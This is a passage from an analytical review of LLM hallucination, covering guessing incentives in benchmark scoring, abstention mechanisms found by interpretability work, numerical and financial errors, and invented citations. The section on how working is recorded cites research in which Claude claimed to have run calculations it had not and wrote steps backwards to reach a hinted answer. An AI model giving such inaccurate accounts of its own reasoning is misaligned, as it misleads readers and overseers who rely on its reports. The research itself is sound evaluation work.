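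The bound doesn't explain every invention. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though web pages and other papers' reference lists mention books and articles repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse store for titles than a database. Their example of a model poorly suited to its task is the trigram model of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so a trigram model can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" and must be wrong at least half of the time, however much training data it has.

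The proof also makes two assumptions that are open to objection. It treats each fact as random and independent of the others, and it assumes that questions in training and in use come from the same distribution. Kalai and colleagues concede that the second assumption is unrealistic and expect more errors without it. I think there would be fewer errors without the independence assumption. That assumption suits birthdays, but a company's name often hints at its industry or country, and a model that uses such hints will guess better than the bound allows.

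### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to stop guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it fails to do so because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Nine of the ten influential tests they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user but 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations.

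On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt stated that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

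This is good evidence that accuracy is a misleading score, but weaker evidence that scoring causes models to guess. Neither paper compares versions of a model trained under different scoring rules. GPT-5-mini also counts slightly against the theory, since OpenAI released it even though abstaining lowered its accuracy.

### Stating the price of a wrong answer

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Let $t$ be the confidence at which answering should become worthwhile. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has probability $q$ of being right can expect

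$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is positive exactly when $q>t$. The table gives the expected score of an answer at three levels of confidence:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer at the first two thresholds and abstain at 0.9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the break-even point at two thirds.) The net score of AA-Omniscience corresponds to $t=0.5$.

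Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty, because no single level of caution suits every use. For example, a made-up capacity limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym.

In February 2026 they tested whether such scoring would favour a simple safeguard. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Subtracting the published scores with a penalty of 1 from those without a penalty gives the share of wrong answers:

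| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed a third to two thirds of the wrong answers, which fits the observation that invented answers tend to change between tries. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. The improvement at zero penalty is less impressive than it sounds, because at that setting the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

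Stating the penalty changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5 without the safeguard scored 0.05 under an unstated penalty of 1 and 0.18 under a stated one. But even when the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models without the safeguard were too confident. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a threshold, so a model that abstains well only on request would still invent answers in ordinary conversations.

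### Whether invention is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable despite the bound, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Their example is a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never invents anything, and it escapes the bound because it abstains far more often than abstentions appear in its training text, which makes $\delta$ large. Adding more abstentions to the training text wouldn't make $\delta$ large by itself, since a calibrated model would only reproduce their frequency. The bound therefore constrains base models, but post-training can break the calibration it depends on.

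*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, but its argument is about computability. The paper considers any list of models that a program could produce one by one, and a list of all possible questions. It then defines a world in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one question in that world, whatever its training.

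The proof works because it counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", which is not an invented claim under the definition used here. The proof also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about birthdays or company accounts. Kalai and colleagues accept that some questions are too hard for any computer, such as a request to decrypt a securely encrypted message, but they count "I don't know" as a valid answer to those too.

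Abstaining has a drawback, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe one version of it mathematically. In their setting, a model sees random examples of true statements and has to produce new ones. A model that only writes "I am a language model" makes no errors but is useless. They prove that a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, usually cannot avoid every false statement while remaining able to produce every unseen true one, even with unlimited examples. If the model also sees false statements marked as false, both goals become achievable for any countable collection of candidate languages (the possible sets of true statements). Feedback in post-training provides such negative examples, but the result assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show how many would be enough.

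### Familiar names inside the model

To abstain at the right moment, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, refusal is the model's default response, and "known entity" features suppress it. A *feature* is a pattern of internal activity that responds to a particular kind of input, here a familiar name. Haiku answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess. They suspect that the same activation happens by accident when a model recognises a name but has little other information about the person.

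Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar signals in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening these signals could make the chat model invent facts about unknown names or refuse questions about known ones. The signal for an unknown name also weakened the components that normally fetch facts about a name. The researchers identified the signals in the base model, but the same signals controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have reused a mechanism from pretraining.

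A model can internally distinguish fake names from real ones and still fail to refuse a question about a fake one. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) examines a direction in a model's internal activity that perfectly separates the two. On questions such as the capital of "Norlandia", activity along this direction made refusal words less likely and pushed the output towards fabrication. The rest of the activity, which mostly served to copy the name into the answer, was about 12 times as large. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post on Llama 3.1 8B, likewise finds that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain.

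*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study so far, tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model wrote its first token, the researchers took its score for the most likely token that begins an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely token that begins an abstention. The sign of the difference predicted whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did carry information about answerability. But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% by model.

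Nguyen and colleagues then located the components responsible, typically about 5% of the total. Components in earlier layers increase the preference for answering, and later ones reduce it, often by too little. Strengthening the answer-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but strengthening the abstention-promoting ones even a thousandfold hardly reduced wrong decisions to answer. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points better than the models at deciding whether to answer.

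This account differs from Anthropic's, in which refusal is the default and familiarity switches it off. The two studies used different models and different questions. Two of the three question sets used by Nguyen and colleagues supply a text that lacks the answer, which tests whether the model detects a gap in its context more than whether it recognises a name. In both accounts, a model can contain a signal that it lacks the answer and still respond with one.

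### Obscure names and made-up ones

If models are less likely to refuse when a name is familiar, they should invent claims more often about real but obscure names than about made-up ones. Fan and colleagues tested this in a side experiment to HALLUHARD with 350 short questions. For art and for research papers, they used the same templates to write 50 questions about obscure real items and 50 about fabricated ones. For example, they asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an artwork that doesn't exist. The obscure papers had fewer than 50 citations. The comparison uses only these 200 questions, because the other 150, on geography, history and science, mix obscure and fabricated items.

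In both fields, models abstained more on the fabricated items and did worse on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a fabricated item leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure one leaves some, which puts the model in "a dangerous middle zone". Training that rewards right answers will sometimes reward a guess about a real painting, but never a guess about a painting that doesn't exist, because only the first can be right.

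Partial familiarity also makes an invented claim harder for the reader to spot, as the example of the invented company shows. If the training data never included the company's name, the model will probably say that it doesn't recognize it. If the company is famous, the training data will have described its plants many times. But suppose the name appeared only in a few trade directories, which list the company as a manufacturer. That is enough for the model to recognize the name and associate it with what usually raises a manufacturer's revenue, such as a new plant. The answer will then combine the correct industry with an invented event, and the correct industry makes the event more believable.

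Some models treat made-up names as real. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 fabricated species of microbe, with explicit permission to answer "NA". In 33.6% of replies, the model assigned the non-existent species to a knowledge group. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5-nano nevertheless had the highest error rate in the main HALLUHARD test, so a model can be very good at spotting fake names and still be unreliable on details. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split between models when it asked about people and projects. Refusals were common for little-known names and almost absent for well-known ones, but some models never refused and wrote a confident biography every time.

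Extra reasoning before the answer has no consistent effect on how often models abstain. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning switched on, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

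## Wrong numbers

A wrong figure may be an invented claim that contains a number, but models also get figures wrong when they have the right evidence. To work out from an annual report how fast a company's revenue grew, a model has to find the right row and years, copy two figures, note their unit and do a calculation. It can make a mistake at any of these steps, even if it gets the others right. Without the report, the model has only its parametric memory, which may contain an old figure or none.

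| Step that failed | Answer | How the figure came about |
|---|---|---|
| Recall without evidence | "Revenue grew 8%" | The model had no report and wrote a typical growth rate |
| Choice of row or year | "2025 revenue was $42.3 million" | The model read the 2024 column |
| Copying | "Revenue grew 1.2%" | The model copied 48,210 as 42,810, then calculated correctly |
| Unit or scale | "2025 revenue was $48,210" | The model dropped "in thousands", which shrinks revenue a thousandfold |
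| Calculation | "Revenue grew 12.3%" | The model divided the increase by 2025 revenue instead of 2024 revenue |
| Date | "The latest annual revenue is $42.3 million" | The model's training ended before the 2025 report came out |

The unit error does not show in the growth rate, because dropping "thousands" from both figures leaves their ratio unchanged. The copying error affects the growth rate more than it affects revenue. Swapping two digits lowers 2025 revenue by 11% but cuts the growth rate from 14.0% to 1.2%.

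*Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about US company filings, has similar classes for wrong periods, wrong units, imprecise figures and faulty computation from correct inputs. The last class combines two different faults, bad arithmetic and the wrong formula. The arithmetic behind the answer 12.3% is correct, so a calculator given the same two numbers would return the same wrong growth rate.

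### One figure, several possible causes

Two answers in the table give $42.3 million, one because the model read the wrong column and the other because it relied on outdated memory. Supplying the new report would fix only the second error. The figure 12.3% could also have different causes, such as a wrong denominator, a guess, or a correct calculation with 2024 revenue miscopied as 42,930.

If an answer shows its working, a reader can usually tell which error produced a wrong number. If the working is "(48,210 − 42,300) / 48,210 = 12.3%", the wrong denominator is visible. If it is "(48,210 − 42,930) / 42,930 = 12.3%", the reader can find the copying error by checking the inputs against the report. The working is most useful when it gives the page, row, year and unit of each input, and the result before rounding.

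A model's record of its inputs and steps shows readers what to check, but it may not show how the model got its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking Claude for the cosine of a large number. Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it inside the network. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted number. The record is still useful because if every input matches the source and every step is correct, the result is right however the model arrived at it.

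Some figures in accounts can also be checked against each other. *FinVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models can verify financial statements, plants errors that make these checks fail. One kind changes the inventory figure so that the items no longer add up to total current assets. Another changes a prior-year figure so that last year's closing balance no longer matches this year's opening balance. If the annual report splits revenue by region, adding up the regions would show that 42,810 is wrong, because they total 48,210. The same check would miss the error if a model took every figure from the 2024 column, because those figures add up too.

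### Tests on financial statements

The step that fails most often depends on the material. *FinMMDocR* (2025) tests financial calculation from documents that mix text and images. Its developers examined 100 errors and found that the most common kind was misreading the document, while only 5 were arithmetic errors. In *FinChain* (2025), a test of step-by-step financial reasoning, stronger models mainly made arithmetic errors and misapplied formulas, probably because its short problems contain less to misread.

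FinChain also compared six models on the same 200 questions. Unit or precision errors affected 1.5% to 6% of the questions, depending on the model. Invented quantities varied far more, from none in two models to 17% in another. In one example, Finance-Qwen assumed a company had 500 million shares and calculated its market value from that.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, gave models complete financial statements, about 16,000 tokens per question on average. Some of the 640 test questions asked for a single indicator and others for a table of several. The researchers ran each question with and without the formula. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in July 2026:

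| Model | One value, with formula | One value, no formula | Table, with formula | Table, no formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6 | 64.9 | 70.7 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5 | 58.2 | 72.8 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 38.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3 | 60.9 | 66.9 | 34.2 |

Without the formula, a model may do the arithmetic correctly but calculate the wrong quantity. Total invested capital, for example, excludes debts that bear no interest. A model may wrongly include "notes payable" from Chinese accounts because the name suggests a loan, but they usually bear no interest.

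Many of the other errors concern time. In one case, a model had to calculate the percentage change in a company's net assets from the same quarter a year earlier. The balance sheet showed net assets only for the end of the period and the beginning of the year, so the year-earlier figure was in another report. The model used the beginning-of-year figure and answered −3.25% instead of −4.22%.

Some questions are designed to lead a model to calculate an answer from insufficient data. For example, interim reports give totals since the start of the year, so fourth-quarter cash flow is the annual figure minus the nine-month figure. When the nine-month report is missing, the correct answer is "Insufficient information", but the model may try to calculate a figure from the annual columns.

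Smaller models, with around 35 billion parameters, also made errors of scale. One model found the right amounts but misplaced the decimal point when converting them to units of 10,000 yuan, giving −1,936.82 instead of −19,368.16.

The scores reported by Tong and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that producing a table reduces a model's capacity to reason. A table counts as correct only if all its values are, and the average table has 7.75 of them. Gemini answered 79.6% of single questions correctly. If each value in a table had the same chance of being right, independently of the others, only 17% of tables would be correct. Gemini got 70.7% of tables right, which corresponds to about 96% accuracy per value. This doesn't prove that tables help, because the values in a table may be easier or share inputs. The paper also describes cases in which a model handled an indicator correctly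 alone and wrongly in a table, but the single question and the table concern different companies.

The scoring formula checks that each correct value appears somewhere in the table, but not that it appears in the right place, so it can miss wrong-year errors. For example, a table that swapped the company's 2024 and 2025 revenue would pass.

The answer key matters at least as much. Three experts audited the test questions and corrected the computer-generated answers. Gemini got 70.7% of the tables right on this test when it had the formulas. It got 26.6% on a development set of similar questions, for which the paper describes no such audit. The most plausible explanation is that many of the development set's answers are wrong. Even among the experts, only two of the three gave the same answer for 171 of the 684 questions they first reviewed.

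### How a model reads and adds numbers

A language model receives a number such as 48,210 as tokens, whereas a spreadsheet stores it as one quantity. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) compared models that have a single token for a three-digit number, such as Llama 3, with Gemma 2, which splits numbers into single digits.

The split can also depend on punctuation. A tokenizer that takes up to three digits at a time from the left splits 48210 into 482 and 10, but it splits 48,210 into 48 and 210 because of the comma. It splits 5910 into 591 and 0. The first token counts hundreds in 48210 but tens in 5910, so the model has to compute each token's place value before it can line up the digits. One wrong token can also change three digits at once.

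Baeumel and colleagues found that the models calculate digit by digit even when a whole number is one token. They identified separate groups of neurons for the hundreds, tens and units of a sum, then tested them by copying activity from one sum into another. In their example, a model adds 347 and 231, which makes 578. When the researchers replace the units group's activity with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer becomes 573, with only the last digit changed to match the other sum.

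The separation is only partial. In Llama 3 8B, such a transplant changed the answer to an addition as intended in 51% of cases for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The main experiments also avoided sums in which a digit carries over to the next column, where the columns cannot be independent. Baeumel and colleagues report that the same mechanisms operate in sums with carries.

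Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths. One estimates the size of the sum, at around 92, and the other determines the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm, roughly like turning a hand around a dial. On a dial numbered 0 to 9, moving nine steps from 6 ends at 5, the last digit of 6 + 9 = 15.

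These accounts are hard to reconcile in detail and concern different models, but none describes ordinary long addition, which repeats one exact step for each column and so works for numbers of any length. A model that assembles an answer from partial results can combine them wrongly and still produce a believable number. For the revenue increase, it might give 5,810 instead of 5,910. The wrong number has the right size and last digit, and few readers would notice that the resulting growth rate of 13.7% is also wrong. Writing out the steps helps because each step is a smaller problem. The four models in the study by Baeumel and colleagues correctly answered at least 98.5% of three-digit sums without carries.

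### Digit frequencies and "Benford's Curse"

When a model is unsure of a digit, the training text may influence which one it writes. In many collections of real figures, such as populations and company accounts, small leading digits are more common than large ones. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit $d$ is

$$P(d)=\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 in 30.1% of numbers and 9 in only 4.6%. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a closely matching skew in the 22.4 terabytes of text assembled to train the open model OLMo 2. They then wrote a test with seven kinds of calculation, including division, equations and number sequences, and more than 1,000 questions of each kind. They chose the questions so that all ten digits appear equally often in the correct answers.

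All six open models tested wrote small digits too often. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits in Mistral-7B's answers, instead of the expected 10%. The skew was stronger at the first incorrect digit of a wrong answer, where the distribution of digits closely followed Benford's law.

The bias also affects copying. Shao and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to double the last number in a list that ended with 2.95, 1.81 and 8.26. The model took 1.81 as the last number, but it correctly chose 1.05 when a list ended with 7.43, 8.51 and 1.05. Over many such lists, it was much more accurate when the correct number began with 1 or 2 than when it began with 8 or 9.

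To find the source of the bias, the researchers measured which digits each neuron promotes. Summed over the whole model, these preferences correlated at 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training text, and the bias emerged mainly in the last layers. The researchers switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, only while the model was writing digits. This corrected some miscopied figures, including a 14100 that a model had rewritten as 14110 in one equation and an intermediate result of −5240 that it had changed to −5241 in another.

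Across four models and four kinds of question, the intervention corrected between 0.2% and 5% of all answers. Overall accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.3 percentage points, so the intervention also made many correct answers wrong. On one task, it corrected 5.0% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so about 5.8% of answers went from right to wrong. Shao and colleagues regard the corrections as evidence that digit bias causes some errors. That is plausible, but the balance of gains and losses suggests that the bias explains only a small share of errors. They do not claim that the training text causes the bias, since showing this would require training models on text with different digit frequencies. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

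Favoring small leading digits is sensible when guessing a figure from real accounts, because such figures begin with 1 more often than with 9. It becomes a fault when the correct figure is in the context or can be calculated. The revenue answer is not evidence for or against this preference, since 12.3% and 14.0% both begin with 1.

### Financial fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a model to a profession by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of specialised examples. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested how fine-tuning affects the figures in financial summaries. They trained one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general model, on about 1,000 examples of financial writing. For a second version, they added 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations.

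All three models summarised the same 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from real annual filings. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, though some gave percentages. Li and Liu sorted unsupported figures by how hard they are to detect. The table shows the share of summaries that their program flagged at each level:

| Level | Example | Original model | Trained on writing | Trained on writing, concepts and calculation |
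|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: an amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit: a large quantity without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit: a trend or percentage | "revenue increased" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 98% instead of 90.8%, but its detailed results support the lower figure.)

Each level needs a different detector. A search for currency symbols next to numbers finds overt amounts. For a bare quantity, the program has to compare the number with the source, and for a trend it has to compare meanings. Two people checked a sample of the outputs, and in the cases where they agreed, the program missed 1% of the overt errors and 47% of the covert-explicit ones.

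Li and Liu attribute the fall in the covert-implicit rate, from 17.9% to 3.8%, to a fault in the detector, so it does not show an improvement. The detector flagged the original model for faithfully repeating phrases such as "remained stable" from the text, and they put that model's true rate near zero. The detector also inflated the original model's overt rate by flagging some dollar amounts that the model had copied correctly from real filings.

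The comparison is cleanest for the 120 texts that mention no sums of money, because any sum in their summaries can't have come from the text. The original model added one to 0.8% of these summaries, the version trained on writing to 96.7%, and the version also trained on calculation to 90.0%. One text reported that a company's data centre revenue had risen by 142%. The original model kept that figure, but the version trained on writing replaced it with company-wide growth of 13%, revenue of USD 1.3 billion and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million.

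The same amounts appeared in summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 3.3 billion" was in 37% of the first version's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" was in half of the second version's. Li and Liu call this "template injection". The models seem to have learned that a financial summary contains revenue, growth and cash flow, and they included all three even when the text did not. In the classification above, these are figures recalled without evidence.

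Li and Liu's results only weakly support their further conclusion that practising calculation makes fabrication worse. Adding calculation raised the rate of overt fabrication only on synthetic texts with amounts, from 58.8% to 95%. On synthetic texts without amounts, both versions fabricated every time. On real filings, adding calculation lowered the rate from 90% to 70% where the text had no amounts, and from 90% to 85% where it had some.

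Another model, trained on 3,500 writing examples to rule out the effect of more training, had an overt rate of 64.6%. This rate is artificially low because, on synthetic texts, the model repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left little room for fabrication. The repetition also affects the 26-point gap between this model and the one trained on calculation, since the gap is measured from the 64.6%, although Li and Liu say it does not.

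The design can show that a short round of fine-tuning is enough to make a restrained model fabricate amounts, but not how common this is, since it covers one small model and training examples that never demonstrated leaving a figure out. Larger models, or models trained on better examples, could behave differently. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on 6,301 worked solutions, and its accuracy without formulas rose from 47.9% to 56.5% on single values and from 15.3% to 19.1% on tables. They mostly measured whether the model got a requested figure right, whereas Li and Liu measured whether a model adds figures that nobody supplied, so a model can improve on the first measure and get worse on the second.

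### When a rounded figure is wrong

The company's exact growth rate is 13.97%, to two decimals. "14.0%" and "14%" are both correct, but "13.9%" is wrong, because it gives one decimal and the nearest tenth is 14.0. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a proposal for checking figures before a program displays them, sets out four rules for deciding whether a figure matches its source:

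- *Exact*: the two values must be equal.
- *Rounded*: they must agree after rounding to a set number of decimals.
- *Alias*: they may differ in how they express scale, such as "48,210 thousand" and "48.21 million".
- *Tolerance*: they may differ by a set margin if the text includes a word such as "about".

Solatorio's formula for the second rule rounds both the displayed figure and the source. If the rule allows whole numbers, "14.4%" would pass when the source figure is 13.97%, because both round to 14. Rounding only the source, to as many decimals as the answer shows, would be safer. "14.4%" would then fail, and "14%" would still pass.

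For the tolerance rule, write $v$ for the source value, $\delta$ for an absolute margin and $\rho$ for a relative one. The displayed figure may differ from $v$ by at most

$$\max(\delta,\ \rho\,|v|)$$

With a relative margin of 5% and no absolute margin, "about 14.5%" is acceptable for the company's growth, but "about 15%" is not. With a relative margin of 10%, both are acceptable.

How exact a number must be depends on its use. Solatorio suggests exact equality for drug doses, one decimal place for economic growth and approximate figures for journalism. The choice of rule can change whether an answer counts as an error. The Philippine economy grew by 5.7% in 2024. The paper's introduction presents an answer of 6% as an error, but a later passage accepts 6 under a rule that allows whole numbers.

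Rounding too early can also produce a wrong result from correct figures. If a model rounds the company's revenue figures to $42.3 million and $48.2 million before calculating growth, it will get 13.9% instead of 14.0%. In an example from FinChain, GPT-5-mini rounded 175.5 credits down to 175 before multiplying by $2.03, and gave a rebate of $355.25 instead of $356.27. A reader who sees only the final amount can't tell whether the model rounded too early or copied a figure incorrectly.

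Extra decimals can also mislead. The report gives revenue to the nearest thousand dollars, so the true growth rate could lie between about 13.969% and 13.974%. A calculator shows 13.9716%, but the accounts do not support the last two digits.

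## Citations that do not exist or do not support the claim

A citation lets a reader check a figure, such as the invented company's revenue, without trusting the model. It can fail in four ways, and each needs its own check:

| What is wrong | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | The model cites a trade survey that nobody wrote | Search for the title in bibliographic databases |
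| The work exists, but its author, title or identifier is wrong | The model cites the 2025 annual report as the 2023 one | Compare each detail with the publisher's record |
| The work is real but does not support the claim | The model cites page 14, on pensions, for the growth rate | Read the page |
| The work supports the claim, but the model did not rely on it | The model remembers the revenue figure from training, then cites the page that contains it | Change the figure on the page and ask again |

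A citation that the model attached afterwards is neither a reference failure nor a content failure, because everything the reader can see is correct.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an early test in which ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic, none of which had a real title. Their PubMed numbers, which identify biomedical papers, led to unrelated papers, so checking only that the numbers worked would not have exposed the false references. A loose title search can also mislead. Nature (2026) describes a citation whose title resembled that of a preprint the researcher Guillaume Cabanac had posted in 2021. The citation gave the journal as Nature, where the preprint never appeared, and its DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) did not lead to the preprint.

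A database lookup can't detect whether a cited source supports the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife. If the model cited a document that names Berlin as the capital, a reader could confirm that it supports the claim, but only an experiment on the model could show whether the model used the document.

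### Distorted and invented references

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten small and mid-sized models for papers on about 100 topics in four fields, without web search. A program looked up the resulting 69,557 citations in three databases and scored each one against its closest match:

$$\text{score}=100\,(0.6\,T+0.2\,A+0.2\,Y)$$

Here $T$ is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of different words in both together, $A$ is the overlap between the author lists, and $Y$ is the agreement on the year. Naser counted a citation as real if it scored at least 80 and as hallucinated otherwise, which gave a hallucination rate of 41.7% of all citations. The hallucinated ones fell into four groups:

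| Score | Naser's category | Share of hallucinated citations | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probable real | 58.3% | 24.4% |
| 50–64 | Near miss | 31% | 12.9% |
| 30–49 | Distant chimera | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Below 30 | Fabrication | 6.0% | 2.5% |

Naser concludes that models mostly distort real works and seldom invent them outright.

The "probable real" citations should not count as fabrications. GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for 75 of them and classified 71 as genuine. A genuine citation can miss the 80 points needed to count as real because its title is incomplete. If the authors and year match, the score is $40+60\,T$, so the titles must share at least two thirds of their words to reach 80, and a missing subtitle often prevents that. A citation of this audit as "How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters", with the right author and year, would match 7 of the 22 different words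 in the full title and score 59, a near miss. The formula can also be too lenient, since a real title with the right year and completely wrong authors scores exactly 80 and counts as real.

Counting the "probable real" citations as real lowers the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. It also shrinks the differences between models. GPT-5-mini's rate drops from 11.4% to 9.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 56.8% to 22.8%, so Claude Haiku 4.5's rate goes from about five times GPT-5-mini's to about two and a half times. Naser says that the three best models are the same under either threshold, but in the paper's own figures GPT-5-nano falls from second place to fifth.

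Some "probable real" citations are still reference failures, because a real paper cited with half its authors missing and the wrong year would score 70. The audit doesn't report how many have a wrong detail and how many just have a shortened title. The web check also depends on a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. In *GhostCite* (2026), another comparison of models, language models averaged 38% accuracy when judging citations, and most did worse than random guessing. Web search should have helped the model, but a human check would have been better evidence.

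The conclusion that outright invention is rare is less secure. An invented title about monitoring bridges will share words with many real titles on the subject, and a matching year adds 20 points to its score, so a near miss doesn't prove that the model was recalling a particular paper. In a sample of 75 citations that scored below 65, the web check found only 8 real ones. Near misses make up about three quarters of that group, so most of them probably don't lead the reader to a real paper. If both samples are representative, about one citation in six failed the web check, far more than the 2.5% that Naser labels fabrications.

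Models did worse on recent papers. When Naser asked for recent advances, 74.1% of the citations scored below 80, compared with 55.0% when the prompt asked for the most important papers. (The overall rate is lower than both, apparently because it includes prompts where the model picked papers from a supplied list.) *GhostCite* reports the same pattern, with rates rising from 27.61% for publications from 2000 to 98.75% for those from 2025. Recent papers have had less time to be mentioned in training text, and some came out after training ended.

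Naser also ran a control condition in which the prompts told the models not to cite papers, and none of the 3,030 answers contained references. Naser concludes that models invent references only when asked for them, but the result shows only that the models followed instructions.

Invented references seldom recur. Citations that a model gave in only one of three runs matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave in two or more. Agreement between models was an even better sign, as titles that only one model gave matched in 16.5% of cases and titles that at least three gave matched in 95.6%. Filtering by repetition is easy to apply, but it probably favours famous papers. *GhostCite* found that well-known titles recur across runs, so the filter may discard the real papers that a specialist would most want to find.

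### Invented references in published papers

Authors can delete a bad reference before they publish, so a model's error rate doesn't show how many invented references reach readers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many do, using 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints and working papers, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

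People also misspell titles and cite works that no database lists, so the researchers first tried to remove innocent mismatches:

1. They searched for each title in two large databases, allowing small differences in spelling and missing subtitles.
2. For titles without a match, GPT-4o-mini removed references to non-academic material such as news articles, and extracted the title again in case the software had misread it.
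3. They looked for the remaining titles on Google Scholar. A title that appeared only in other papers' reference lists counted as real if it had at least three mentions, since a single mention could come from the paper under investigation.

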